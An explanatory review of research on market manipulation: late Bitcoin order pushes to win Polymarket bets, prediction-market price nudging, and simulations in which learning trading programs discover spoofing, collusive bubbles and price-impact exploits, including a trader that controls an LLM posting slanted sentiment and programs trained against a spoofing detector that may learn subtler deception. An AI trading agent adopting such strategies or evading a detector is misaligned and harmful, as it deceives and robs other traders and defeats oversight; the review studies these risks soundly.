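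Bitcoin trading could have changed for other reasons between 2025 and 2026, so comparisons among windows after the launch are more informative. Pushing Bitcoin's price helps a bettor most when the bet is still close. In about 6% of windows, the contract's price was between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The late rise in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in those windows as in the others.

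Bitcoin's price also reversed part of the late move in the ten seconds after settlement, about a quarter of it in the close windows and a tenth in the others. News should have a lasting effect on the price, so this reversal suggests that some of the late orders carried no information. But most of the move lasted, and these windows probably also contained a good deal of ordinary trading.

Dai and colleagues flagged the tenth of windows, 1,613 in all, with the most lopsided order flow in the last ten seconds. Net flow in those seconds was at least 16 times its typical size earlier in the same window. The flag uses neither the contract's price nor its result. In flagged windows where market prices implied at least a 90% chance for one side and the late orders went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for sides with the same support in unflagged windows. In the closest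 contests, the underdog won 65% of the time when late orders went against the favourite, compared with 41% normally.

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of every wallet (account). They identified 821 wallets as manipulators, out of about 243,000 that traded the contract. These wallets made $8.2 million in the flagged windows and roughly broke even in the rest. In the flagged windows, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and market makers, the firms or programs that stand ready to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

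### Whether the late orders were manipulation

Dai and colleagues selected the 821 wallets because each had traded in at least five flagged windows and earned at least $2,000 across them. The group's profit in those windows is therefore partly a result of the selection, and they acknowledge that some members may have been lucky or well informed. The blockchain shows who held the contracts, but not who placed the orders on Binance or why.

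The difference between 34% and 1% is strong evidence that late orders decided many bets, but weaker evidence that the people who placed those orders wanted to decide them. The flag picks out windows with very large late orders, and a large order can change the result whatever its purpose.

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can reduce that risk by buying Bitcoin. Dai and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting this explanation. First, once the market price implies a more than 90% chance of one outcome, small changes in Bitcoin's price barely affect the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Yet late orders against the favourite overturned a third of those bets. Second, market makers' exposure built up steadily over the five minutes, but net buying on Binance was still close to zero after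 215 seconds, and the last ten seconds alone accounted for about $1.7 million.

The argument from near-certain bets is stronger. In a close window, a tiny price change in the last seconds can determine whether the contract pays $1 or nothing. A market maker's risk therefore rises sharply at the end, and it may hedge more. Dai and colleagues accept that hedging could make sense in close windows. Those windows also had the largest rise in late orders, so hedging may explain part of the increase, even if it can't explain the near-certain bets that failed.

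Manipulation can also hurt people who never trade with a manipulator. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers can't tell whether a late buyer has news or is only trying to win a bet. If they suspect manipulation, they raise their price less after any late purchase. Late buyers then pay less for Bitcoin, but the price contains less information. The smaller increase also hurts an ordinary holder of an "up" contract who needs a late purchase to lift the price after an early fall.

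In a numerical example, the manipulator makes only about 4% of contract purchases. That still reduces an ordinary buyer's chance of winning from 50% to 47%, although the contract costs 50 cents. The more often dealers expect a push, the less each push moves the price, which also limits the manipulator.

### Settling on an average price

On 7 August 2026, after press coverage of an early version of the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. From 14 August, the average covered the last 60 seconds. Under that rule, pushing the price during only the last ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as much as before.

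Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second average. They used the same threshold to flag windows in both periods. The table shows how often the underdog won.

| Market's confidence in the favourite | Before: unflagged windows | Before: late orders against the favourite | After: unflagged windows | After: late orders against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
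| 50–60% | 40% | 66% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 32% | 59% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 19% | 49% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 10% | 49% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Before the switch, confidence is the market's price ten seconds before the end. After the switch, it is the price when the averaging period begins, because most of the average is already fixed by the last ten seconds.

After the switch to averaging, late orders stopped helping the underdog and stopped clustering in close windows, where pushing the price would have mattered most. The late rise in order flow had been about 3.3 times as large in close windows as in the others, but now there was no detectable difference. This is some of the best evidence for manipulation in the study, because traders reacting to Bitcoin news would have little reason to care how Polymarket settles its bets. Hedgers might care, since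 averaging also makes the contract less sensitive to price moves in the last seconds.

Profits also fell. Dai and colleagues applied their profit test to the 79 days before the switch and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in flagged windows. Over the next 79 days, the same wallets made $8,000 in such windows. This drop is weaker evidence than the change in results, because a group chosen for its past profits would probably have earned less later under any rule, and the publicity may have scared some traders away. Only 323 of the wallets traded the contract after the switch. The researchers also checked whether manipulators had adapted by spreading their orders over the full minute, and found little sign of it.

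A longer contract seems to help as well. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal afterwards. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the bet. CME Group, a large futures exchange, already uses averages of 30 or 60 seconds for its hourly event contracts.

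### A bet on what someone will say

When a bet is on one person's choice of words, averaging can't limit that person's influence on the outcome. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, take bets on which words people will use at public events such as company earnings calls. DL News reported that Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said at the end of its earnings call on 30 October 2025 that he had been distracted by the betting on what Coinbase would say. He then closed the call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), those words were part of an $84,000 betting market across the two platforms.

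Armstrong's speech was an action channel. The bets were on whether someone would say the words on the call, so they could pay out regardless of what anyone believed. Reciting five listed terms costs nothing and always works, whereas pushing Bitcoin's price across a line takes large orders and can fail. Even the wallets identified as manipulators lost money as a group in 38% of the flagged windows.

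The recital would count as outcome manipulation only if its purpose was to profit from a bet. The head of a company worth $90 billion had little to gain from an $84,000 market, but the same market could tempt an employee who helps write the script.

### Attempts to move only the forecast

Economists have paid more attention to people who trade to move a market's forecast without interfering in the event itself. For example, politicians have bet on themselves to look more likely to win. Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, found evidence suggesting that a single large trader manipulated a prediction market.

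The usual view has been that attempts to manipulate prices have only brief effects. If someone pushes the price of a $1 contract on an event with a 50% chance up to 60 cents, other traders can profit on average by betting against it, which brings the price back down. In a model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because the chance to win the manipulator's money attracts informed traders. In a racetrack experiment, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

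Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested the usual view with a much larger field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where people bet to win money for charity and a place on leaderboards. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

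A trader on Manifold can move a price without another trader taking the other side, because an automated market maker does so. It holds "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. The price of a "yes" share is the number of "no" shares divided by the total, so if the market maker holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. Someone who then spends about 106 units of the platform's currency receives about 201 "yes" shares. That leaves roughly 904 "yes" and 1,106 "no" shares and raises the price to 55%.

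Other traders pushed prices back, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, this happens because some traders think the new price is wrong and bet against it, while others treat it as a sign of what other people know and adjust their own beliefs. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders and more activity, and where another platform had a market on the same question. A follow-up on markets where traders could exchange the currency for US dollars gave broadly similar results.

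The experiment shows that small shifts can last, but not that large ones can. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a five-point change may have lasted because the new price still looked plausible. Manifold also had only about 10,000 active users at the time, and busier markets might correct such changes faster.

The older argument holds only if the manipulator cannot change the event. If a trader pushes a contract's price too high and then makes the event happen, the people who bet against that trader lose. In the Bitcoin windows, the price on Binance began to return to its earlier level, much as expected from the older research, but only after the contract had settled.

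## Simulated traders that move prices by trading alone

Whoever pushed Bitcoin's price to win five-minute bets presumably meant to do it, but a program told only to make money might do something similar without anyone having planned it. The firm could stop the share program's forecasts and commentary and leave it only the trading account. Researchers can put such a program into a simulated market, run the same trading days with and without it, and measure which prices move and who loses money.

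### How an order influences other traders

Most exchanges publish an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders read it for hints about future prices. Many waiting buy orders suggest strong demand, perhaps from people with good information, so traders who see them raise their own offers.

*Spoofing* exploits traders who infer demand from other traders' orders. A spoofer places large orders that it means to cancel before anyone accepts them, then makes real trades at the price the false demand has produced. No shares change hands through the false orders, so they can move the price only by changing what others believe. They are therefore a speech channel, but a narrow one, because an order can convey only an interest in buying or selling at some price.

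Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated markets with 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each with a rough private estimate of the share's value. Some traders set their prices from that estimate alone. Others also looked at which recent offers had succeeded, estimated each price's chance of success, and chose the price with the highest expected gain.

The researchers let traders choose among eleven strategies, seven that ignore the order book and four that use it, and searched for mixes in which no trader would gain by switching. In 16 of the 18 market settings, these mixes included traders who used the book. Markets with such traders also generally had more accurate prices and larger total gains from trade.

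Wang and Wellman then added a spoofer with hand-written rules, which kept a buy order for 200 shares in an order book that otherwise held about 12 or 30 on each side. For each mix of traders, they ran 20,000 pairs of simulations that differed only in whether the spoofer was present. The spoofer raised prices in every mix where some traders read the book and had no effect on prices where none did. Where most traders were readers, the rise kept growing for much of the session, because their higher offers reinforced one another's mistake. Readers lost money, and traders who ignored the book gained some of it.

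The spoofer's own gain was small. In the smaller market, spoofing raised the average profit of a trader that bought below the share's usual value and sold above it from 201.8 to 206.1, or about 2%. In the larger market, it raised the average from 46.3 to 50.5, or about 9%.

When the ordinary traders could choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer of them read the order book, but in most settings some still found it worthwhile despite the false orders. So spoofing doesn't depend on the researchers filling the market with gullible traders. But the spoofer did not learn its strategy, so the model doesn't show whether a learning program would find it.

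### A program that learns to spoof

The earlier paper *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards, to study what encourages traders to spoof. In a later version of that work, the researchers gave the program ready-made honest and manipulative actions to choose from, so it only had to learn when manipulation is profitable.

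In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a learning program more basic actions. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who set prices from their own valuations and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. The program continually estimated how much each action would earn in each situation, which it described with up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had unfilled orders. Its reward was its trading gain or loss in dollars, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange.

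Byrd tested two versions of this program. One could only buy at the going price, sell or wait, and it earned about $405 a day. The other could also place buy orders below the going price and cancel or replace them. After ten simulated days of training, it earned about $24,000 to $121,000 a day, depending on the size of those orders.

To check how it was earning this money, Byrd had trained a neural network to recognise spoofing. The training data came from 2.6 million sequences of twenty orders and cancellations, about 3% of them by a hand-written spoofer. The detector scores each sequence from 0 to 1, and on sequences not used in training it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. The table compares the two learners with fixed-rule programs and with two versions trained using the detector.

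| Program | Its average daily profit | Detector score | Average daily loss of an order-book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Learner with three actions | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Learner with all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
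| Learner with spoofing actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

The losses exclude the reader with the fastest connection, which did better than the others. The profit in the fourth row is for the largest waiting orders Byrd tested.

These figures are averages per trader, and gains and losses cancel out across the whole market. With the unrestricted learner present, the ten order-book readers together lost about $7 million a day. The learner received less than 1% of that money, so the damage from spoofing can be more than a hundred times the spoofer's profit. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book.

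The program learned the sequence of actions on its own, and its reward did not refer to spoofing. But Byrd had made the sequence fairly easy to find. The program had at most 128 situations to distinguish and six actions to choose from, one of which cancelled waiting orders and placed new ones in a single step. Byrd had also confirmed beforehand that fixed spoofing rules using the same kinds of situations and actions would make money.

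Much of the profit also depended on the other traders' failure to adapt. Each of the ten readers could lose three quarters of a million dollars in a day and trade the same way the next. In Wang and Wellman's markets, where no trader could gain by switching strategies, spoofing added only a few percent to profits. Byrd's experiment is therefore good evidence that a program can arrive at spoofing without anyone intending it, but a poor guide to how much spoofing would earn against people who can adapt.

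Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that the problem isn't specific to one learning method. In their model, too, manipulation is unintentional and arises only when individually harmless actions occur in a particular order. They conclude that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange would allow algorithms to learn to manipulate.

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...", and official guidance adds that reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. Byrd suggests that a program that learned to spoof by accident might therefore not break the rule.

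### Training against a spoofing detector

Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to prevent spoofing. The first multiplies the program's reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a $100 profit from a sequence that scores 0.8 counts as $20. In the second, the detector scores each possible next action together with the program's recent orders, and the program becomes less likely to choose actions with high scores.

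Both methods cut the average score by about 90% or more, and the programs still earned roughly fifty times as much as the learner with three actions. Byrd concludes that the programs remained profitable without learning to spoof.

The losses in the table give some reason for doubt. Order-book readers still lost about $84,000 a day each, compared with less than $2,000 when the learner had only three actions. Some of the difference may come from legitimate uses of waiting orders, but the programs may also have learned to mislead the same traders in a milder way that the detector wasn't trained on. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Byrd defines spoofing as a high detector score. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

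The detector is also limited to analyzing orders. In a later experiment, reported in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd also let a learning trader post on a social media feed.

### Inflating a bubble and selling before it bursts

A trader can also mislead others with purchases that it fully intends to make, if enough people buy simply because the price has risen. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a model developed with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji that has three kinds of trader:

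- Trend-followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling.
- Arbitrageurs trade against prices that have moved away from the share's real value, but constraints limit how much they can do.
- A few large speculators have information about the share's real value, and can move the price.

Suppose good news raises the value of a $100 share to $105. Speculators who traded only on the news would stop buying at $105. If they buy above that price, trend-followers join in and might push the price to $115, where the speculators can sell to them. When the price returns to $105, the trend-followers lose money. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

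Economists have known about this incentive for decades. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators may amplify the effect of trend-followers instead of correcting it. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a version of their result for learning programs. It is harder to determine whether several speculators can carry out such a plan together without communicating.

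Dou identifies two obstacles. Once the price reaches $115, each speculator would do best by selling just before the others. If they all expect this, each has a reason to sell earlier still, and the bubble may never form. The others also can't easily punish a speculator who abandons the plan if no large bubble has appeared.

The researchers replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) distinguishes "reactive" programs, which only adjust to past outcomes, from planning programs, which can better anticipate how events will develop. Planning matters because paying $108 for a share worth $105 looks like a mistake unless you consider who will buy it later.

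When the share's real value rose in the simulations, the planning programs pushed the price above it. They then sold gradually, and the price fell back to the real value. They coordinated without sending messages, using rules under which certain price movements trigger a change in how they trade. Goldstein describes this rise and fall but doesn't say how large the bubbles or profits were.

The effect depends on both the speculators and the traders they exploit. Reactive programs did not produce it, although in related work, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that learning speculators can collude to keep their profits high. According to Dou, planning programs converge on creating bubbles when trend-following is strong. If few people chase rising prices, speculators who push the price too high have nobody to sell to.

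Learning therefore explains the coordination, which economists had thought difficult without communication. The researchers created the opportunity for it by putting trend-followers into the market. Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms give more credible results than experiments on people, because an algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That may be true of the speculators, but many trend-followers in a real market would be people, who might stop chasing prices after losing money a few times.

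### Manipulation without trend-followers

Other simulations provide figures for a simpler case with only one manipulator. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates one large trader among 20,000 small ones who tend to follow recent price moves. For example, each small trader has a 57% chance of buying after a 5% rise over five days. The large trader is a small neural network, and the researchers used an evolutionary search to find the version with the highest return over 2,000 trading days.

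The network learned to repeat a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, pushed the price up for another 38 by buying and selling at the same time, sold gradually over 130 days, and waited 28 days for the price to recover. Its average return over 20 test runs was 37.7%, or about 4% a year.

Zhou and colleagues found that the price cycle may not require herding by the small traders. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, the price still swung by 2.17% without small traders, compared with 2.27% with them. The researchers attribute the cycle to the rule that turns orders into price changes. Under this rule, an order's effect grows with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

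Such a rule can reward manipulation. Suppose an order for 100 shares moves the price by 10 cents, and a trader pays or receives the average of the prices before and after each order. Four purchases of 100 shares each take the price from $100 to $100.40, at an average cost of $100.20. Selling all 400 shares in one order lowers the price by only 20 cents, so the trader receives $100.30 a share and makes $40. If price changes were proportional to order size, the sale would bring the price back to $100 and the profit would be zero.

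Zhou and colleagues show that the cycle survives without small traders, but not that it stays profitable, and they only report training the network with herding strengths above zero. They also say that price changes proportional to order size would eliminate the cycles, but they contradict themselves about whether a market of small traders would be stable under such a rule. They call it stable in their abstract, but in their analysis they call it unstable once herding is moderately strong.

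Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, isolate the price rule more cleanly, because their market contains no other traders who could be misled. The learning program has 21 steps to buy and sell, and must start and finish with no shares. It can't profit from a general rise in the share price, so any expected gain must come from its own effect on the price. Larger orders also cost more to carry out, as in practice.

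The program found profitable manipulation when random price movements were moderate, even with little training data. It also did better than a rival method that was given the correct equations but had to estimate the size of the price effects from the same amount of data. When random movements were small, those estimates were accurate and the rival did better. When random movements were large, neither method found the opportunity for manipulation, although it still existed. Random price movements can therefore keep a program from learning to manipulate a market, much as chance hides the small rewards of exaggeration from a forecaster that learns by trial and error.

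In this market, the profit comes entirely from a formula that the researchers chose. Real prices do respond less than proportionally to large individual orders, but real traders could notice a repeated pattern and trade against it. The experiment shows that a learning program can find such a weakness in a market, but not that the weakness can be exploited in real markets.

Some simulations assume manipulation from the start. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained a "manipulator" by adding a bonus for changing its position often. Its trades could not affect prices, and it never interacted with another trader. When markets fell, its losses lasted longer than those of the other programs, but this is not evidence about whether a program rewarded only for profit would learn to manipulate.

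## A simulated trader that learns to post

The learning traders in the previous section could influence others only through their orders. If the firm lets the share program post commentary again, the program can also talk up a share it has bought, so trading and posting each make the other more profitable.

### A small model of trading and posting together

The following model is only an illustration and does not come from any study. Let x be the number of shares the program buys and m the slant of its posts, where zero is neutral and a positive number is favourable. The price would rise by d without any posts, and the posts raise it by a further bm, so b measures how strongly the audience responds. The program's profit is

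x(d + bm) − x²/2 − m²/2

The first term is the number of shares multiplied by the price rise. The second is the cost of a large position, such as the risk of holding it. The third is the cost of slanted posts, such as lost readers or trouble with regulators. A negative x is a bet that the price will fall, and a negative m is a post slanted to push the price down.

Let d be 1. Without posts, the program does best by buying one share, for a profit of 0.5. If it can also post, its best position for a given slant is x = d + bm, and its best slant for a given position is m = bx. Solving the two together gives

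x = d/(1 − b²)  and  profit = d²/(2(1 − b²))

With b = 0.5, the program buys 1.33 shares, slants its posts by 0.67 and earns 0.667, a third more than before. Most of that gain depends on combining the larger purchase with the slanted posts. Buying 1.33 shares without posting would lower the profit to 0.444, because the extra shares would cost more than they bring in. Slanting the posts by 0.67 while holding one share would raise the profit only to 0.611.

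| Audience response b | Best position | Best slant | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 2.63 |

As b rises toward 1, profit grows slowly at first and then very fast, because a bigger position makes it worth slanting posts more, which in turn makes it worth taking a bigger position. At b = 1 the formula no longer applies, because a larger position would always be more profitable. In practice, costs would rise faster than the model assumes, or readers would stop responding to the posts.

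Suppose b is 0.5 and the program also publishes a forecast on Monday. The forecast accounts for the posts the program will make, so it predicts a rise of 1.33, and the price rises by exactly that much. Without the posts, the price would have risen by only 1. An honest analyst who had worked out d correctly but didn't know about the posts would have forecast 1 and been wrong, so ranking the two by accuracy would put the manipulator first.

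In the model, if d is zero and b is below 1, the program earns the most by neither trading nor posting. With a moderately responsive audience, it therefore gains by exaggerating a price move it already expects, but not by inventing one.

### Giving a learning trader a social media feed

In a 2025 experiment on sentiment manipulation, Byrd compared a learning trader's results with and without posts. It is believed to be the first study of a learning trader that also controls a language model. The simulated exchange replayed historical Nasdaq orders from five days for nine heavily traded securities (eight stocks and one fund). Two programs, a learner and a follower, added their own orders to the same order book. They could use up waiting offers and so move the price, but the historical orders did not change in response.

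The learner acted about every 30 seconds. It received its own holdings, its unfilled orders and the last 20 snapshots of the order book, taken five seconds apart. From these it produced two numbers:

- The first, between −2 and 2, was an order to sell or buy that many thousand shares. The learner could own at most 1,000 shares, or owe at most 1,000 that it had borrowed and sold.
- The second, between −1 and 1, was its "sentiment" towards the share, from extremely negative to extremely positive.

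The learner's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action. The reward included no term for posts, and the learner had no information about what either number meant.

Byrd trained it with an algorithm called TD3, which uses two kinds of neural network. An "actor" chooses the two numbers, with random variation during training so that it tries new combinations. Two "critics" estimate how much reward will follow from a given choice in a given situation. After each action, the algorithm corrects the critics using the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next. For that value, it uses the lower of the two critics' estimates, because programs of this kind tend to overestimate. It then adjusts the actor towards choices the critics rate higher.

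If favourable posts tend to come before profits when the learner owns shares, the critics' estimate for posting favourably while owning shares rises, and the actor does it more often. The algorithm can also credit a post for a sale that happens well afterwards, because with the settings used, a reward 50 minutes later still counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, wrote the learner's posts. Software turned the learner's second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and prompted the model to write as an opinionated stock analyst who felt that way about the share, using the latest orders and any information it had about the company. One very positive post about Apple presented both buying and selling as good news and predicted a "MAJOR MOONSHOT".

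Misleading content could come from the tone of a post, which the learner's reward could select, or from the details, which came from a language model that the training didn't change. Another post accused someone of a pump and dump and falsely stated that traders had sold ten thousand Apple shares within minutes. That invented sale was the language model's error. A misleading tone that the learner chose because it earned more reward would be a deceptive claim in the sense used here, even if every detail in the post were true.

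About once a minute, the follower read a random sample of the posts that had appeared since its last action. A second language model, RoBERTa, labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The follower added up the confidence for each label and traded on the label with the highest total, so two positive posts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 would outweigh one negative post with 0.95. Byrd based this rule on the habits of small investors who read forums such as Reddit's WallStreetBets. The rest of the feed consisted of more than 500,000 posts that Llama wrote about the historical orders.

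Byrd first tested each program alone. The learner averaged about $518 a day on the same hour of trading it had trained on, and the follower averaged about $11. When both traded in the same market without posts from the learner, the learner's average rose to $533 and the follower's fell to a loss of about $17. These figures come from 180 trials, 20 for each security, and serve as the baseline. In another 180 trials, the learner's posts also went into the follower's feed.

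| Average daily result | Learner does not post | Learner posts |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | $533 | $803 |
| Follower | −$17.30 | −$19.75 |

The learner's mean profit was 50% higher with posting, and it improved for seven of the nine securities. The follower lost 14% more. Byrd concludes that the learner was using its posts to influence prices for its own benefit.

### Whether the learner really learned to manipulate

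The profits varied enormously from trial to trial. For most of the securities, the standard deviation was above $1,500, several times the $270 difference between the two averages. Byrd reports no significance test, but the published tables allow a rough one. The following calculation is the present author's, not Byrd's. Treating all the trials as independent, the standard error of the difference is

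√(sum of all 18 variances ÷ 20) ÷ 9 ≈ $197

The gain is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If posting had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $116 to a gain of about $656.

A better calculation could make the evidence look stronger or weaker. Both sets of trials used the same five days, and some days offered much bigger profits than others. Comparing the two sets day by day would remove that variation and might strengthen the evidence. But repeated trials on the same day are not fully independent, so 20 trials contain less information than the calculation assumes. The tables give only summaries for each security, which is not enough to make either correction.

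The count of seven securities out of nine adds little evidence. Nine tosses of a fair coin produce at least seven heads about 9% of the time, and share prices often move together, so these were not nine independent tests.

The change in profits is also odd for a program that was moving prices in its own favour, because that should have improved its good trials as well as its bad ones. Posting coincided with fewer bad trials, but the good trials barely changed. Averaged over the nine securities, the lower quartile of the learner's profit rose from a loss of $783 to a loss of $45, and the median rose from $704 to $1,173, but the upper quartile rose only from $2,025 to $2,124.

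A possible explanation is that the learner bet on the wrong direction less often. Its results for Nvidia without posting ranged from a loss of $3,633 to a profit of $3,656, about what a trader holding the maximum 1,000 shares would lose or gain if the price moved $3.65. When each trial is close to a bet on direction, a few more correct bets can raise the average by hundreds of dollars. Posting might have helped the learner find the right direction during training, or the additional correct bets might have been luck.

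The follower's results give little evidence that the posts misled it. It lost an extra $2.45 a day, and the same kind of calculation gives a standard error of about $14. It did better on five of the nine securities when the learner's posts were in its feed. The increase in its average loss came from Amazon, where its mean result went from −$20 to −$78. Its extra loss was also less than 1% of the learner's extra profit. The learner could still have profited by misleading it, because a misled trader can move the price at which everyone else trades, but in the spoofing experiment the misled traders' own losses were huge.

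The learner may also have had little influence on the follower. The background posts came from orders drawn at a rate of 100 a minute, while the learner posted about twice a minute. If the follower sampled all posts equally, only around 2% of what it read came from the learner. Byrd does not report whether the follower gave the learner's posts any priority.

In the small model above, m = bx, so the slant always has the same sign as the position. A direct test would check whether the learner likewise praised shares it owned and criticised shares it had bet against. This would be simple, since the learner produced both a slant and a position at every step, but the paper reports no such comparison. Another useful test would have the learner post with a randomly chosen tone. If its profit rose just as much, the gain could not have come from choosing the tone well.

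All the results with posting also come from the same trading hour the learner had practised on. After going through that hour five times, a program can predict fairly well which way the price will go. When Byrd tested the learner alone on a later half-hour of the same day, its average profit fell from $518 to $20. Nobody knows whether posting would help it in a market it hasn't practised on.

The follower never learned from its losses. Byrd suggests replacing it with a program that could learn when to ignore the feed, much as people can learn to discount what they read.

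The experiment shows that someone can connect a trading algorithm to a language model and reward the pair only for profit, and that nothing in such a design prevents manipulation. It does not show that this learner manipulated anyone. The evidence for learned spoofing is much stronger, because the gain in profit was far larger and a detector recognised the orders as spoofing.

### Whether posts move real prices

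In the small model, the value of posting depends on the response b, which a simulation's designer can choose. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to real shares after people published AI-written commentary about them.

They compared two websites. On Seeking Alpha, editors review every article before publication, and authors must disclose their holdings in the companies they cover. On WallStreetBets, posts appear immediately, and users can be anonymous and run several accounts. The researchers collected 57,581 articles from Seeking Alpha and 64,848 posts and comments from WallStreetBets, published between December 2022 and December 2024. They used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to estimate the probability that AI had written or helped write each one.

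GPTZero was right 98% of the time on the researchers' test set. About 90% of that set was AI text, but AI text was a small minority on both websites, so false alarms matter more in the real data than the test result suggests. GPTZero's estimate of the share of AI content in Seeking Alpha articles reached 13.7% in late 2023 and fell to about 3% after the site banned it. Its estimate for WallStreetBets rose slowly to about 7% by the end of 2024.

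On Seeking Alpha, the tone of AI-written articles helped predict returns. When an AI article was one standard deviation more optimistic, the share's return over the next five trading days was about 0.2 percentage points higher. The same increase in optimism in a human article predicted a return 0.15 points lower, a difference of 0.35 points.

If this were the first half of a pump and dump, the price should fall back once buyers stop responding to the article. Hirshleifer and colleagues found no reversal over the following five trading days, though their test would miss one that took longer than two weeks. They also found that purchases by small investors predicted returns better on days with AI articles, and that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed afterwards. Writers used AI more when covering an unfamiliar company or one with little news coverage. All this fits writers using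 AI for research. In terms of the small model, readers seem to have learned from the articles about d, the rise that was coming anyway.

The results for WallStreetBets look more like speculation. After days with at least one AI post about a share, trading volume was higher and the price was probably more volatile. The odds of a "lottery event" in the next five trading days were also 44% higher after an AI post. In a lottery event, a share has its best day in 21 trading days and the gain is in the top tenth across all shares. The link between a post's tone and the tone of its comments was at least twice as strong for AI posts as for human posts. The 2026 version of the study by Hirshleifer and colleagues also reports that AI-assisted posts on the forum were associated with more emotional content.

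But the tone of those posts did not predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five trading days or the five after that. A trader who holds the share and wants to profit from posting needs the price to move in a chosen direction, so extra volatility is little use if the trader can't tell which way the price will go.

The posts may not have caused the volatility. AI use on WallStreetBets was 44% to 55% above its average after three days of unusually heavy buying by small investors. Excitement about a share could have led people both to write posts with AI and to trade wildly. The estimates of volatility and lottery events adjust for the previous month's returns and volatility and for the number of posts, but not for that recent buying. Hirshleifer and colleagues present their results as associations. They also didn't observe what the posters were trading, so the study can't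 show whether anyone was using both channels.

*X Bots and Earnings Announcements* (Hanousek, Hanousek and Sokolov, 2025) offers stronger evidence that bots, accounts that post automatically, affect share prices. It uses failures of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep bots out, and failures of the tools bots use to get past them. Both kinds of failure changed what bots could do without changing how the companies were performing. The affected shares had unusually low returns when the puzzles stopped working and unusually high returns when the bots' tools stopped working. The effect did not obviously benefit anyone, however. Bot activity also predicted lasting disagreement among investors, which is different from persuading them all to buy.

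Bots that promote a share seem to have an effect closer to the one assumed in the small model. Bradley, Hanousek and Svoboda (2025), in *Bot-Induced Social Media Manipulation and Stock Market Distortion*, found that such bots produced sharp price rises followed by partial reversals. CRA, a consulting firm, lists the study in its *Insider Trading & Market Manipulation Literature Watch* (2026). The reversals suggest that part of the rise had no basis in the company's value, but they do not show whether the people running the bots owned the shares.

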